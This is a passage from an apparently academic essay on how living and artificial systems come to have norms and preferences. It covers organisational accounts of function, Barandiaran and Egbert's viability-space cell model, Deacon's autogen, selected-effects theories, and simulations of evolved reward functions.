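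A trait malfunctions when it meets the second and third conditions but not the first. The puzzle is that if a heart has a function only because it helps to maintain the body, a heart that has stopped helping seems to have no function that it could fail to perform.

Mossio and colleagues avoid this by assigning functions to types of trait and comparing each organism with others of its class. Organisms in a class may have several "regimes of self-maintenance", or different ways of staying alive. People need a beating heart in every regime, but they can live without sight if they find other ways to get food and move around. If a person's eyes fail, the eyes malfunction relative to the regime that relied on them, even if the person then does well in another. Mossio and colleagues accept that these classes and regimes depend on the context. But this means that whether a particular heart is malfunctioning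 depends partly on how biologists group organisms, which is awkward for a theory meant to find the standard within the system.

Christensen and Bickhard (2002), in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, suggest how the standard could lie within the individual. They object that the usual theory of functions, based on natural selection, mainly explains how parts came to be present and treats the organisation of the living body as a side issue. They open with Aristotle's remark that a hand separated from the body is not a true hand. Their own account starts from the processes by which an organism maintains itself, and holds that a process has a function if it contributes to that maintenance.

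They explain failure with the idea of *dynamic presupposition*. An activity dynamically presupposes the conditions it needs to help maintain the system. The kidneys can clean the blood only if blood keeps reaching them, so their activity presupposes a working heart. When the heart weakens, it falls short of what the other organs in the same body require, and nobody has to compare it with other hearts. Barandiaran applies the idea to his protocell, in which B works properly when its concentration and reaction rate match what the other components presuppose.

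Dynamic presupposition also applies to the bacteria that swim towards compounds they do not take up. Swimming up a gradient helps keep a cell alive only if there is something useful at the top. If there isn't, the swimming rests on a false presupposition, so the cell has made a mistake even though its swimming mechanism worked perfectly. On this view, feeding is better than starving by the cell's standard, and a high concentration is better only when it helps the cell feed.

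### The 2009 definition of agency

A system may have a standard without acting on it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde therefore define an agent as an autonomous organization that can adaptively regulate its coupling with its surroundings, following norms that its own viability conditions set.

An *autonomous organization* is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The *coupling* is the two-way influence between a system and its surroundings. A system *regulates* the coupling when it changes the conditions under which this influence happens, and the regulation is *adaptive* if it helps maintain some of the system's own processes. The *viability conditions* are the conditions that must hold for the network to continue.

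Three conditions follow from the definition, and Barandiaran and colleagues give an example to illustrate each of them:

- There must be an individual system. A gas in a container fails this condition because only the container holds it together.
- The system must be the source of the regulation. A cold kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.
- The regulation must follow a norm that the system generates. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body but do not serve any such norm.

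A bacterium meets all three when it steers towards food in a way that depends on its metabolism. A system can be the source of an action without supplying the energy for it. The wind supplies most of the energy for a bird's glide, but the bird is still acting when it tilts its wings to reach a particular place.

Ashby's homeostat does not create a standard through self-maintenance, because its existence did not depend on what it did. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a subsystem acts as an external constraint when it follows a fixed norm regardless of how the rest of the system is organised. By that test, Ashby's relay was external to the homeostat even though he had built it into the machine.

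Because the definition doesn't mention metabolism or life, the processes in the network could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, provided that they keep one another going. A habit might then have its own standard, by which a missed day is a setback even if the person would be better off without the habit. The definition therefore allows one body to contain several standards that can conflict.

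### Recent versions of the position

Theorists have recently tried to say more exactly how much organisation an agent needs. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept that closure is the basis of agency but deny that it is enough. They emphasise that a living system's constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds, and they distinguish four conditions:

- A system has *autonomy* if it regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
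- It has *goal-directedness* if its activity tends to keep it viable.
- It has *agency* if it changes its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- It has *open-endedness* if it can rebuild the variables and norms that determine what will count as viable for it in future.

They present these as conditions that may overlap, not as stages that every system must pass through in order. The fourth condition allows a system's standard to change, whereas the basic argument from self-maintenance seems to give every system the same aim, continued existence.

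López-Díaz and Gershenson also think that Maturana and Varela, and later Moreno and Mossio, risk treating agency as a special property of living things without explaining how it emerged. They group the 2009 definition with Ashby's work as too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also settle into stable behaviour. This seems unfair to the 2009 definition in the case of thermostats, since a thermostat doesn't maintain the processes it consists of. A flame is harder to exclude, because its combustion, vaporisation and air current depend on one another, and the current brings in the oxygen that keeps them all going. Whether the flame counts as an agent depends on whether drawing in air is regulation or just part of burning. The requirement of anticipation would exclude the flame, because it does nothing to prepare for running out of wax.

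Rajan and colleagues (2026) combine the main versions of the position in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They take the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's idea that an organism produces everything that brings about its own transformations, and they use autopoiesis for the biological detail and Bickhard's work for the link to norms. They conclude that computation can't generate norms because an observer decides which physical events count as computing. The argument from self-maintenance can't support this conclusion by itself. Even if observers decide what a machine is computing, the machine might also maintain itself, and its standard would then come from the self-maintenance.

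### Why the regress stops

The regress argument showed that a system must begin with a standard it did not choose for being better. Those who ground standards in self-maintenance can agree. They accept the weak inheritance claim, since a protocell needs earlier molecules and a supply of energy. But they reject the strong claim, because those molecules had no standard. B could make the membrane too slowly only once the reactions and the membrane depended on each other.

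Something still has to start the circular dependence, and Barandiaran suggests that chemistry can. Random collisions produce many kinds of molecule, and if one of them happens to speed up the reactions that produce it, its concentration will rise. This happens without anything ranking the molecules, which is close to what Ashby meant by selection in a "purely objective sense". The process could assemble a system that has a standard from parts that have none.

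A modern cell, by contrast, comes from a parent cell that already had a standard. People who hold this position accept that history, but they think the cell has its standard because of how it works now. Suppose a chemist built an exact copy of the cell from bottled ingredients, so that it had no parent. Nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, as López-Díaz and Gershenson point out, but such a copy would still starve without sugar, and on this view starving would be as bad for it as for the original.

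## Minimal models in which a system sets a standard and follows it

The copied cell would starve without sugar, but if its only standard is to stay alive, nothing goes wrong for it until it dies. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its waste can't escape fast enough. By that standard, the cell does as well at 56°C as at 30°C, and nothing still alive has ever failed. Even the thermostat's standard is finer, since 15 degrees counts as better than 12.

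A system can also have a need and do nothing about it. Someone in a room filling with carbon monoxide needs fresh air, but she can't smell the gas, so she doesn't go to the window. Barandiaran and Egbert found a similar gap between needs and behaviour in earlier models. Some modellers had set the limits of survival by hand and studied how a system could stay within them. Others had let the limits arise from simulated chemistry but gave the system no way to behave. Barandiaran and Egbert used Canguilhem's distinction between *establishing* a norm and *following* one, and built a model that covers both.

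### Di Paolo's adaptivity

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who later helped write the 2009 definition of agency, had proposed an answer in 2005. The theory of autopoiesis also had an all-or-nothing problem, so he added a capacity to it, which he called *adaptivity*. A system is adaptive if, when its state comes close enough to the boundary of viability, it can tell changes that move it towards the boundary from changes that move it away. It must also slow or reverse the dangerous changes before it reaches the boundary. For example, people start shivering long before the cold could kill them.

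Under this definition, a living system can fail, because it can drift towards the boundary without responding. Barandiaran and Egbert thought Di Paolo was right to include the direction and speed of change, but they found his definition hard to use for measurement because it doesn't specify how close to the boundary is close enough or how to quantify a tendency.

### A metabolism in one equation

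Their own model reduces a cell's metabolism to two quantities. A stands for all the molecules that the metabolism makes and that help to make more of their own kind. F stands for the food and energy that the cell takes from outside. There are two reactions:

2A + F ⇌ 3A

A → waste

In the first, two molecules of A turn a molecule of food into a third A, and the reaction can also run backwards. In the second, A breaks down. With square brackets for concentrations, [A] changes at the rate

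d[A]/dt = −kb[A]³/6 + kf[F][A]²/2 − kd[A].

The first term is the loss from the backward reaction, the second is the gain from food, and the third is the loss from breakdown. The constants kb = 0.45, kf = 1 and kd = 1 set the speed of each. Breakdown grows in proportion to [A], the gain from food in proportion to its square, and the backward reaction in proportion to its cube, so which of them wins depends on how much A there is. With [F] held at 1.4, the equation gives these rates:

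| [A] | Gain from food | Loss from backward reaction | Loss from breakdown | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 0.60 | 2.00 | +0.20 |
| 9 | 56.70 | 54.68 | 9.00 | −6.98 |

At this food level, the cell has stable states at [A] = 0, which is death, and at [A] = 7.57, with an unstable state between them at about 1.76. A cell that starts below the unstable state, at 1 for example, shrinks to zero. A cell that starts above it settles at 7.57, growing if it starts at 2 and shrinking if it starts at 9.

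If we set the rate of change to zero and divide by [A], we find the food level at which a living cell neither grows nor shrinks:

[F] = 0.15[A] + 2/[A].

The right-hand side has a minimum of about 1.09, which it reaches when [A] is about 3.65. If the food level is below about 1.09, the only stable state is death, however much A the cell starts with.

Barandiaran and Egbert plot [A] against [F] and call the result a *viability space*. They divide the part of it where the cell is alive into three regions:

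- In the *viable* region, the cell will persist if the food level stays as it is.
- In the *precarious* region, it will die if the food level stays as it is, but a rise could still save it.
- In the *terminal* region, it is still alive but will die however the food level changes.

Barandiaran and Egbert get a terminal region by assuming that food can't increase arbitrarily fast, for example because a membrane limits how quickly it enters. The equation alone doesn't produce one, since for any cell with some A left, there is a food level high enough to rescue it.

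### Need in degrees

How much food a cell needs depends on its condition. Barandiaran and Egbert don't give figures, but one can calculate them from the equation. At a fixed food level, a cell with [A] = 5 persists once [F] passes about 1.1. A cell with [A] = 2 needs 1.3, one with [A] = 1 needs about 2.15, and one that has run down to 0.5 needs nearly 4.1. All four cells are alive, so the bare standard of survival doesn't distinguish them, even though some need much more food than others.

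Barandiaran and Egbert's own measure is the slowest constant rise in [F] that would bring the cell into the viable region in time, taken at each point in the precarious region. They call these minimum rates the *normative field*. A cell with plenty of A and little food needs only a slow rise, because it can live on its reserves in the meantime, while a cell with little of either needs a steep one.

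Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, explains why a rate is the right measure. An animal that hasn't eaten for a day can make up the shortfall gradually, and it could put off eating for a while and still live. If the norm were only to eat before it is too late, the animal would do nothing wrong by waiting until the last possible moment. A minimum rate already applies while the animal waits, and it rises the longer the animal goes without eating.

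The normative field is zero throughout the viable region. At [F] = 1.4, a cell with [A] = 2 and a cell with [A] = 7 are equally free of need, although the first would be in danger much sooner if food ran short. The model therefore has degrees of danger but not of doing well. In discussing the enactive theory that grew out of Varela's work, Barrett asks whether a purely "proscriptive" norm, one that only rules things out, can account for creativity and enjoyment. The question may not matter for a cell, but it does for anyone trying to explain human preferences in the same way.

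### Cells that climb towards food

So far the cell has a need but no way to meet it. Barandiaran and Egbert next put it in a flat environment with a single peak in food concentration and tried two rules for how it moves.

The first rule imitates the runs and tumbles of *E. coli*. Every hundredth of a time unit, the cell compares the current food level with the previous one and tumbles if it detects a drop. A small random error sometimes makes this comparison wrong. After each tumble, the cell runs for at least a tenth of a time unit.

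Barandiaran and Egbert show three cells that started at different distances from the peak and moved for five time units. One began by moving slightly the wrong way and died. It was climbing by the time [A] had dropped to about 2, but not fast enough. Another started in the precarious region, where it would have died if it had stayed put. It climbed, turned away from the peak, climbed again into the viable region, left it, and returned. The third also survived. Barandiaran and Egbert present these as typical paths but give no survival rates, so the runs don't show how often cells survive. The second cell is still enough to answer the all-or-nothing objection, because it survived after making two mistakes.

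They define norm-following as behaviour whose effect on the cell's place in the viability space correlates positively with the normative field. In this model, the cell follows the norm when it moves so that the food level rises when the cell needs it to, and goes against the norm when its behaviour lowers the food level. The first cell was therefore following the norm even as it died, because it was moving in the right direction, though too slowly to survive.

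The second rule removes chance. The cell heads straight for the peak, at a speed proportional to its distance x from it:

[F] = 2e^(−x²) and dx/dt = −0.1x, so d[F]/dt = 0.2[F] ln(2/[F]).

Whether a cell survives now depends only on its starting conditions. A cell with [A] = 5 at a spot where [F] = 1 will die if it stays there, because it needs an [F] of about 1.1. If it climbs toward higher [F], then according to the equations it reaches that level after about 0.7 time units, when [A] is still around 4.4, and it survives. A cell with [A] = 1 cannot survive even by climbing, because it needs an [F] of 2.15 and the highest [F] in this environment is 2.

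The first of these cells starts in what Barandiaran and Egbert call the *adaptive* region, the part of the precarious region where behaviour can save the cell. The second starts in the *futile* region, where behaviour can't save it. A richer environment or a faster cell would make the futile region smaller, but a cell in the terminal region will die in any environment. They found that a cell that climbs survives from a larger set of starting points than one that can't move.

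### What came from the chemistry and what the modellers put in

The model's limits, 1.76 and 1.09, follow from its reaction rates, whereas Ashby chose the homeostat's 45-degree limit himself. Barandiaran and Egbert chose these reactions because they produce two stable states, so it's no surprise that the model has a boundary. The model is still informative because its boundary needs no separate part. The homeostat had a relay at its limit, and the model cell has no equivalent.

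Barandiaran and Egbert accept that, as an odd consequence of this, the norm doesn't cause anything. The norm consists in what would happen to the cell at various food levels, and nothing in the cell's present state contains it, so they call norms "virtual". The cell can respond only to some quantity, such as [A] or [F], that happens to vary with the norm.

They put in the tendency to climb towards food by hand. It responds to [F] and ignores [A], so a well-fed cell climbs exactly as a starving one does. This does no harm in their model, where more food is always better. But Barandiaran also describes a version in which a cell that takes in too much can burst. Suppose the original cell burst when [A] reached 10. It could live indefinitely at [F] = 1.4, with [A] settling at 7.57. Under the second rule, though, it would keep climbing towards the peak, where [F] is 2 and [A] would head for about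 12.2, and it would burst. Barandiaran points out that if the bursting point is low enough, there is no viable region, and the cell has to alternate for ever between eating too much and eating too little.

Barandiaran and Egbert concede that their cell follows its norm blindly. By Di Paolo's definition it arguably isn't adaptive, because it can't detect whether it is moving toward or away from the boundary of viability. They also don't claim that it is an agent. A single self-producing reaction isn't enough to make an individual, and the surroundings drive all of the cell's movement.

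To fix this, they suggest making movement depend on [A], or on [A] and [F] together, so that the state of the metabolism steers the cell. Such a cell would stop following the gradient of a compound it couldn't use. They had already modelled bacteria that work this way, and they cite experiments that found a link between metabolism and movement in many species.

The modeller still has to connect [A] to the movement the right way round. If the connection were reversed, a starving cell would swim away from food, and it would do very badly by the standard that its metabolism still set. So the chemistry can supply the standard, but something else has to fit the behaviour to it. In a simulation, the programmer does this. For real bacteria, Barandiaran and Egbert note that biologists assume natural selection did it.

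### The autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has worked since 2006 on a thought experiment in which the damage that threatens a system also sets off its repair. *Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) describes this system, called the *autogen*, as simpler than a virus.

The autogen model combines two kinds of chemistry. In the first, two catalysts produce each other. One turns a raw material into the second catalyst, and the second turns another raw material into the first, along with a by-product. In the other, called self-assembly, the by-product molecules fit together into a closed shell, much like the protein coat of a virus. The shell grows fastest where the catalysts are most active, so it tends to trap some of them inside, and the reactions then stop. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are plentiful, the catalysts start making more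 of themselves and more shell, and the shell closes again.

Left alone, each process would bring about its own end. The catalysts would use up their raw materials and drift apart, and the shell would run out of molecules to grow with. In the autogen, the shell keeps the catalysts together and the catalysts supply the shell. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this mutual dependence the "hologenic constraint". They think this constraint is what persists through each cycle of damage and repair, since new molecules gradually replace the old ones. They conclude that the autogen's target is its own persistence and that it benefits from its own activity, which on their view gives it a norm.

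The autogen does better than the model cell in one respect, because its repair follows from the chemistry that makes up the system and nobody has to add a rule for it. But like the model cell, it can't detect whether conditions suit repair. If the shell breaks where there are no raw materials, the catalysts still spill out and may drift too far apart to rebuild anything. An intact autogen also does nothing, so it isn't precarious in the way a cell or a flame is. It can be broken, as a vase can, but it doesn't have to keep working to stay in one piece.

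García-Valdecasas and Deacon distinguish two kinds of end state to argue that the closed shell is more than the point where the chemistry comes to rest. A *terminal* state is one that a process reaches unaided and then stops, as when sugar has spread evenly through a cup of tea. A *target* state takes work against such tendencies, as when a book is lifted onto a shelf. They count the closed autogen as a target because it keeps the ability to rebuild itself, which its two processes would have used up if they had run separately.

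The distinction between a target and a resting state is weaker than it looks. Catalysis and self-assembly are both spontaneous, and in the autogen each is held back only by the other. Whether their joint result is a target or an unusual resting state seems to depend on whether keeping the ability to rebuild matters to the autogen, which the model was supposed to establish. The autogen also remains a thought experiment, although García-Valdecasas and Deacon say they have described it in enough detail for chemists to test.

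### Metal balls in an electric current

García-Valdecasas and Deacon compare the autogen with a laboratory system that Kondepudi and colleagues described in 2020 as an analogue of a living thing. When a current passes through metal balls in a liquid, the balls arrange themselves into branches. The branches fall apart when the current stops, and the same or similar ones form when it returns. An experimenter can also break the branches up mechanically.

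The balls maintain an ordered pattern only while energy flows through them, so they meet the first step of the argument from self-maintenance. García-Valdecasas and Deacon deny that the balls have a norm. The balls may return to their pattern after a disturbance ends, but they don't counteract it, whereas the autogen begins to repair itself when it breaks. This describes the difference fairly, though it comes from the autogen's defenders.

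Barandiaran and Egbert's equation suggests another difference, which doesn't depend on whether repair counts as opposition. If the experimenter switches the current off for a week, the metal balls can regain whatever they lost once it returns. A shortage can do the model cell lasting harm, because once [A] reaches zero, every term in the equation is zero and no amount of food will produce any A. An autogen whose catalysts have scattered can't recover either. If a standard needs something at stake, the cell and the autogen meet that condition and the balls don't, even though all three need a supply from outside.

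### Malfunction as a departure from the normative field

The all-or-nothing problem also applies to parts of the body, since a weak heart still keeps its owner alive for the time being. Barandiaran discusses a later version of Mossio and colleagues' account that ties malfunction to regulation: a part malfunctions when the body begins to shift to a different way of maintaining itself and the part doesn't change as needed. When a person has to run from danger, for example, her nervous system speeds up her heart, and her coronary artery malfunctions if it doesn't widen enough to carry the extra blood.

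Barandiaran objects that this account misses some clear cases of malfunction. If the artery stiffens and carries too little blood while she is resting, no shift has taken place, so the account doesn't count the artery as malfunctioning. If her nervous system fails to respond to the danger at all, the account doesn't count that as a malfunction either, unless some higher mechanism was regulating it. He thinks the problem comes from treating functions as all or nothing and allowing degrees only in malfunctions. Bodies mostly regulate themselves by small adjustments, and a heart is seldom wholly at rest or wholly under stress.

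He proposes to compare what a part does with the normative field. For the parts of the body that control temperature, there are four possibilities:

- They *function* if they warm a chilled body, or cool an overheated one, as fast as it needs.
- They *subfunction* if they change its temperature in the right direction but too slowly.
- They *malfunction* if they cool a body that needs warming, or act at random.
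- They are *nonfunctional* if they do nothing, which is a fault only when the body needs them to act.

In these terms, the simulated cell that died while climbing was subfunctioning at the end.

A shortfall doesn't show which part caused it. If a cell is short of food, its uptake mechanism may be too slow, or it may be steering badly. Barandiaran suggests varying each part within its realistic range to find which change would make up the shortfall. The cause may lie further back than the part that failed. If an inhibitor is blocking the uptake channels because the enzyme that normally neutralises it is missing, uptake has failed, but the missing enzyme is responsible.

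Whether we blame a part depends on what it could realistically do. A damaged uptake mechanism may already be working at its limit. If we judge what it could do by its damaged state, no realistic change to it will help, and we will blame the steering instead. To avoid this, we need to know what an undamaged mechanism could do, and the obvious way to find out is to look at other cells. That would bring back the comparison with a class, which organisational theorists had hoped to do without.

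Barandiaran's discussion of kidneys suggests that we can identify a fault from the strain within one body, without comparing that body with its ancestors or neighbours. When one kidney fails, the other grows and filters more, so the blood may stay as clean as before. But the extra work gradually scars the remaining kidney, and the rest of the body, including the layout of its veins and arteries, is also arranged for two kidneys. This answer works as long as compensation causes strain. If the second kidney could do the work of both for a lifetime without strain, the body's layout would be the only evidence left that the first was defective, yet a doctor would still call the first kidney diseased.

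## The case that natural selection supplies the standard

People who trace standards to natural selection can explain why the doctor is right about the kidney. We have kidneys because they cleaned our ancestors' blood, and animals whose kidneys did this well left more offspring. The function of a kidney is therefore to clean blood, and a kidney that has stopped doing so has failed, even if the other kidney fully compensates.

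Philosophers call this the *selected-effects* account of function. A trait's selected effect is the past effect that explains why natural selection kept it. Ruth Millikan developed a general version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander defended one closer to biologists' usage in "Functions as Selected Effects" (1991). On both versions, a heart that can't pump is still for pumping, because pumping is why selection kept hearts. Hearts also make a thumping sound, which doctors find useful, but no animal left more offspring because of it, so a silent heart that pumped well would have nothing wrong with it.

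### Why malfunction seems to need a history

Supporters of the account argue partly by ruling out the alternatives. A heart's function can't depend on what it can do now, because a stopped heart can't pump. Nor can it depend on what most hearts do, since an epidemic could damage nearly all of them at once. Millikan points out that almost every sperm dies without reaching an egg, yet fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for. A heart's evolutionary history stays the same whatever happens to the heart today. On this account, a lump of muscle that pumps nothing still counts as a heart because it descends from hearts that pumped.

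The list of alternatives leaves out Christensen and Bickhard's account, under which a weak heart is defective because it doesn't do what the other organs in the same body need. An account based on selection history does better only where a part fails without harming the rest of the body, as with the kidney.

Selection history is less helpful for determining what a standard is about. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were mostly insects, but it will also snap at a pellet. Millikan holds that the frog's target is food, so snapping at the pellet is a mistake. Neander thought the target was whatever the frog's visual system picks out, in this case a small, dark, moving thing, so snapping at the pellet is not a mistake. The history fits both views, because the frog's ancestors got food by snapping at small, dark, moving things. The same problem arises for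 *E. coli* when it swims towards a compound it can't use.

### A duplicate with no ancestors

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, which walks home. Davidson was interested in whether the copy would have thoughts, but its heart poses just as much of a problem. The heart has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account it has no function and can't malfunction, even if a valve leaks and the copy dies.

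Millikan accepts this. She says her theory explains what functions are, much as a chemist's theory explains what water is, so it doesn't have to match what people would say about an imaginary case. Neander made a similar point about an accidental copy of a cow, which wouldn't belong to the species because it had no cow ancestors.

The chemist's copy of a living cell is a less fanciful version of the problem. Suppose it divides many times, and some of its descendants lose the ability to climb sugar gradients and starve. Climbing now has a selected effect in the survivors. A survivor's swimming has a function that the original copy's lacked, even if the two cells match molecule for molecule, because some of the survivor's relatives died. A defender can reply that being the oldest person alive also depends on other people's deaths. But it is hard to believe that whether something has gone wrong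 with a cell depends on other cells' deaths in the same way.

### Whether the rival account is historical too

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez denied in 2016 that the selected-effects account really differs from the view that grounds standards in self-maintenance. The duplicate seems to separate the two, since a copied heart keeps its owner alive whatever its past, but their argument concerns traits that benefit the next generation. Producing milk uses a good deal of a mother's energy and does nothing to maintain her, yet nobody doubts that her mammary glands have a function. Organisational theorists had replied that the self-maintaining system includes both parent and offspring. Artiga and Martínez pointed out that, on that view, a mother has her glands because earlier mothers' milk kept their daughters alive. That explains the function by what a trait did in past generations, just as the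 selected-effects account does.

Matteo Mossio and Cristian Saborido answered that this misunderstands closure, which is defined without reference to past or future, and that the relevant system is the larger one containing parent and offspring, not the whole line of descent.

The reply works better for hearts than for milk. A heart pumps blood to the body that repairs it, so it helps maintain itself within one life. Milk feeds a calf that grows its own udder rather than repairing its mother's, so the udder helps maintain itself only if we count the two udders as the same part of a single system. Artiga and Martínez therefore have a good case about traits that serve offspring, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the body. Even for those traits, the two accounts differ, because only the selected-effects account requires that some variants did better than others.

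### Campbell's nested selectors

A heart has a function but no preferences. Natural selection can explain preferences only if it produces a ranking that guides what an animal does, and the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell proposed how it could.

Natural selection is a slow and often deadly test of behaviour. If some berries are poisonous, the animals that eat them die, and over many generations their kind becomes rarer. An animal that finds poisonous berries bitter can spit them out in a second and try something else. Campbell called such a mechanism a *vicarious selector*, because it eliminates bad options in place of natural selection. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses taste to explain the idea, and adds that even a cell's membrane is a simple selector, since it lets in some molecules and keeps out others.

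Selectors can also stand in for other selectors. Pain makes an animal withdraw from a thorn before the thorn does serious damage. An animal that can recognise a thorn bush, and imagine walking into it, avoids the pain as well. Campbell described the result as a nested hierarchy, in which later, more abstract tests stand in for older, more direct ones. Any of these tests can be wrong. For example, an animal that goes by taste will eat poisonous fruit if it is sweet. Heylighen answers that selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically, and that further selectors have accumulated to catch the errors of earlier ones.

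Heylighen says that values begin with self-production, and that selection then built the mechanisms for telling what helps a system from what harms it. Self-production matters more to him than selection, as his view of artificial intelligence shows. He describes the training of language models as a kind of selection, but he denies that the models have values of their own. His main reason is that they don't maintain themselves.

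### Why preferences and not fixed responses

Selection has given animals fixed responses to some situations. The economist Arthur Robson asked in "Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?" (2001) what an animal gains by ranking outcomes instead. In his model, individuals repeatedly choose between gambles. The possible outcomes, such as different foods, and their effects on the number of offspring stay the same from one generation to the next, but the gambles keep changing. Selection can't have tested a response to a gamble that no ancestor faced, but it can attach a value to each outcome and leave the individual to learn the odds.

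Suppose, for example, that there are ten foods and each patch of ground offers three of them with equal chances. There are then 120 possible patches. An animal with a fixed response to every pair of patches needs 7,140 responses, whereas an animal that ranks patches by their average value needs only ten values, one for each food. If an eleventh food appears, the first animal needs another 6,390 responses and the second needs one more value.

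Robson explains where the preferences that decision theorists take for granted could come from. In "The Descent of Preferences" (2021), the philosopher David Spurrett gives a related account based on an animal's body. He takes preferences to be real psychological states that represent the expected value of the actions open to the animal. They are of little use to a bacterium that can only run or tumble, but a crow can use the same beak and the same ten minutes to eat, hide food or drive off a rival, so it needs some way to compare the returns. Spurrett was partly answering Kim Sterelny, who thought that built-in drives could settle most such choices without preferences.

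Heylighen disagrees with Robson and Spurrett on one point, saying that an animal's selectors act locally and never combine into a single scale of value. An animal with several selectors still has to do one thing at a time, so something must resolve conflicts between them, but this could happen case by case without a common scale. Robson's and Spurrett's arguments don't rule that out, because they show how a common scale would be useful but don't show that animals have one.

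Experiments on animals support the more general claim that selection has installed preferences for things other than food and safety. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review some of them in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to food, which is how psychologists once explained animals' liking for exploration. Unlike a learned reward, exploring also keeps its appeal when food stops following it.

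### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

An animal that learns needs a way to judge whether a new habit is an improvement. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, apply the regress argument to that judgment and conclude that the animal must have at least one evaluation that it didn't learn.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built a simulation in which such evaluations could evolve. Their agents move around a grid that contains plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network scores the agent's current situation with a single number. The agent inherits this network and can't change it. The action network selects the next move, and learning alters it throughout the agent's life. If a move raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent becomes more likely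 to make that move in similar situations. An agent that inherited high scores for being near predators would learn to approach them and would die early.

Agents that gather enough energy reproduce, with mutations, and those that run out of energy or health die, without anyone grading them. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, report that populations with both evolution and learning took longest to die out. Populations that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

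Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps:

| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
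| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, no evolution or learning | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

As in the original, agents that evolved and learned outlived agents that learned without evolving, but by only about 60 steps. Agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents that both learned and evolved.

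These results give weak support to the idea that selection supplies useful goals, but they are also a weak test of it. Selection can do little in 2,000 steps, and Ackley and Littman had followed a population for more than three million. The success of learning alone is still puzzling. Without inheritance, selection never shapes the evaluation networks, so most of these agents were presumably learning to pursue arbitrary goals. Perhaps a few had good goals by luck, and a few may be enough because a run lasts until the last agent dies.

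In the early generations of the long run, the population varied little in the genes that made agents score food highly, but a lot in the genes for their initial behaviour. Later this reversed. Ackley and Littman argued that agents at first had to learn to approach food, and needed the right goal to learn it. Once mutations had produced agents that approached food from birth, the goal mattered less, and selection stopped weeding out bad versions of it. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its size.

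An agent born late in that run could walk towards food while its evaluation network scored food as bad. Selection has supplied two conflicting standards for this agent. On the selected-effects account, the network is malfunctioning, because selection originally kept it for steering agents towards food. But the network is also the only part of the agent that ranks anything, and by its ranking, each step towards food makes the agent worse off.

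Batali and Grundy thought that Ackley and Littman had made the problem too easy, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which agents died and which reproduced. In Batali and Grundy's own worlds, agents received no such hint. In one, the agent's situation is a string of four binary digits, and each of its four actions flips one of them. A string with two 1s raises the agent's fitness (its reproductive success), a string with three or four lowers it, and any other string leaves it unchanged. In some of these worlds, the evolved evaluations were fairly accurate but systematically distorted, and the distortions often improved the agents' behaviour.

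### How far the best reward departs from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied the same kind of distortion by separating two measures. One is a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life from outside. The other is a reward function r, which scores each state from inside and drives the agent's learning. If h is the life of an agent that learns from r in a randomly chosen environment, the best reward function is

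r* = argmax E[F(h)],

the r that gives the highest expected fitness.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps it from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one gave the highest fitness:

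| State | Gain in fitness | Best inner reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |

Like fitness, the inner reward is higher in any state without hunger than in any state with it. Unlike fitness, it penalises a hungry agent for being thirsty, by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had a penalty of this kind, but agents with a stronger aversion to thirst drank more and ate too little. The higher reward for being thirsty when not hungry looks perverse, but an agent spends so little of its life without hunger that Singh and colleagues ignored those states when they measured the penalty.

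In the second experiment, the best reward function departs further from fitness. Two boxes hold food, which escapes if the agent opens a box and doesn't eat at the next step. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent does in that time can raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still penalized a hungry agent 0.04 less for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned how to open them when the food arrived, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

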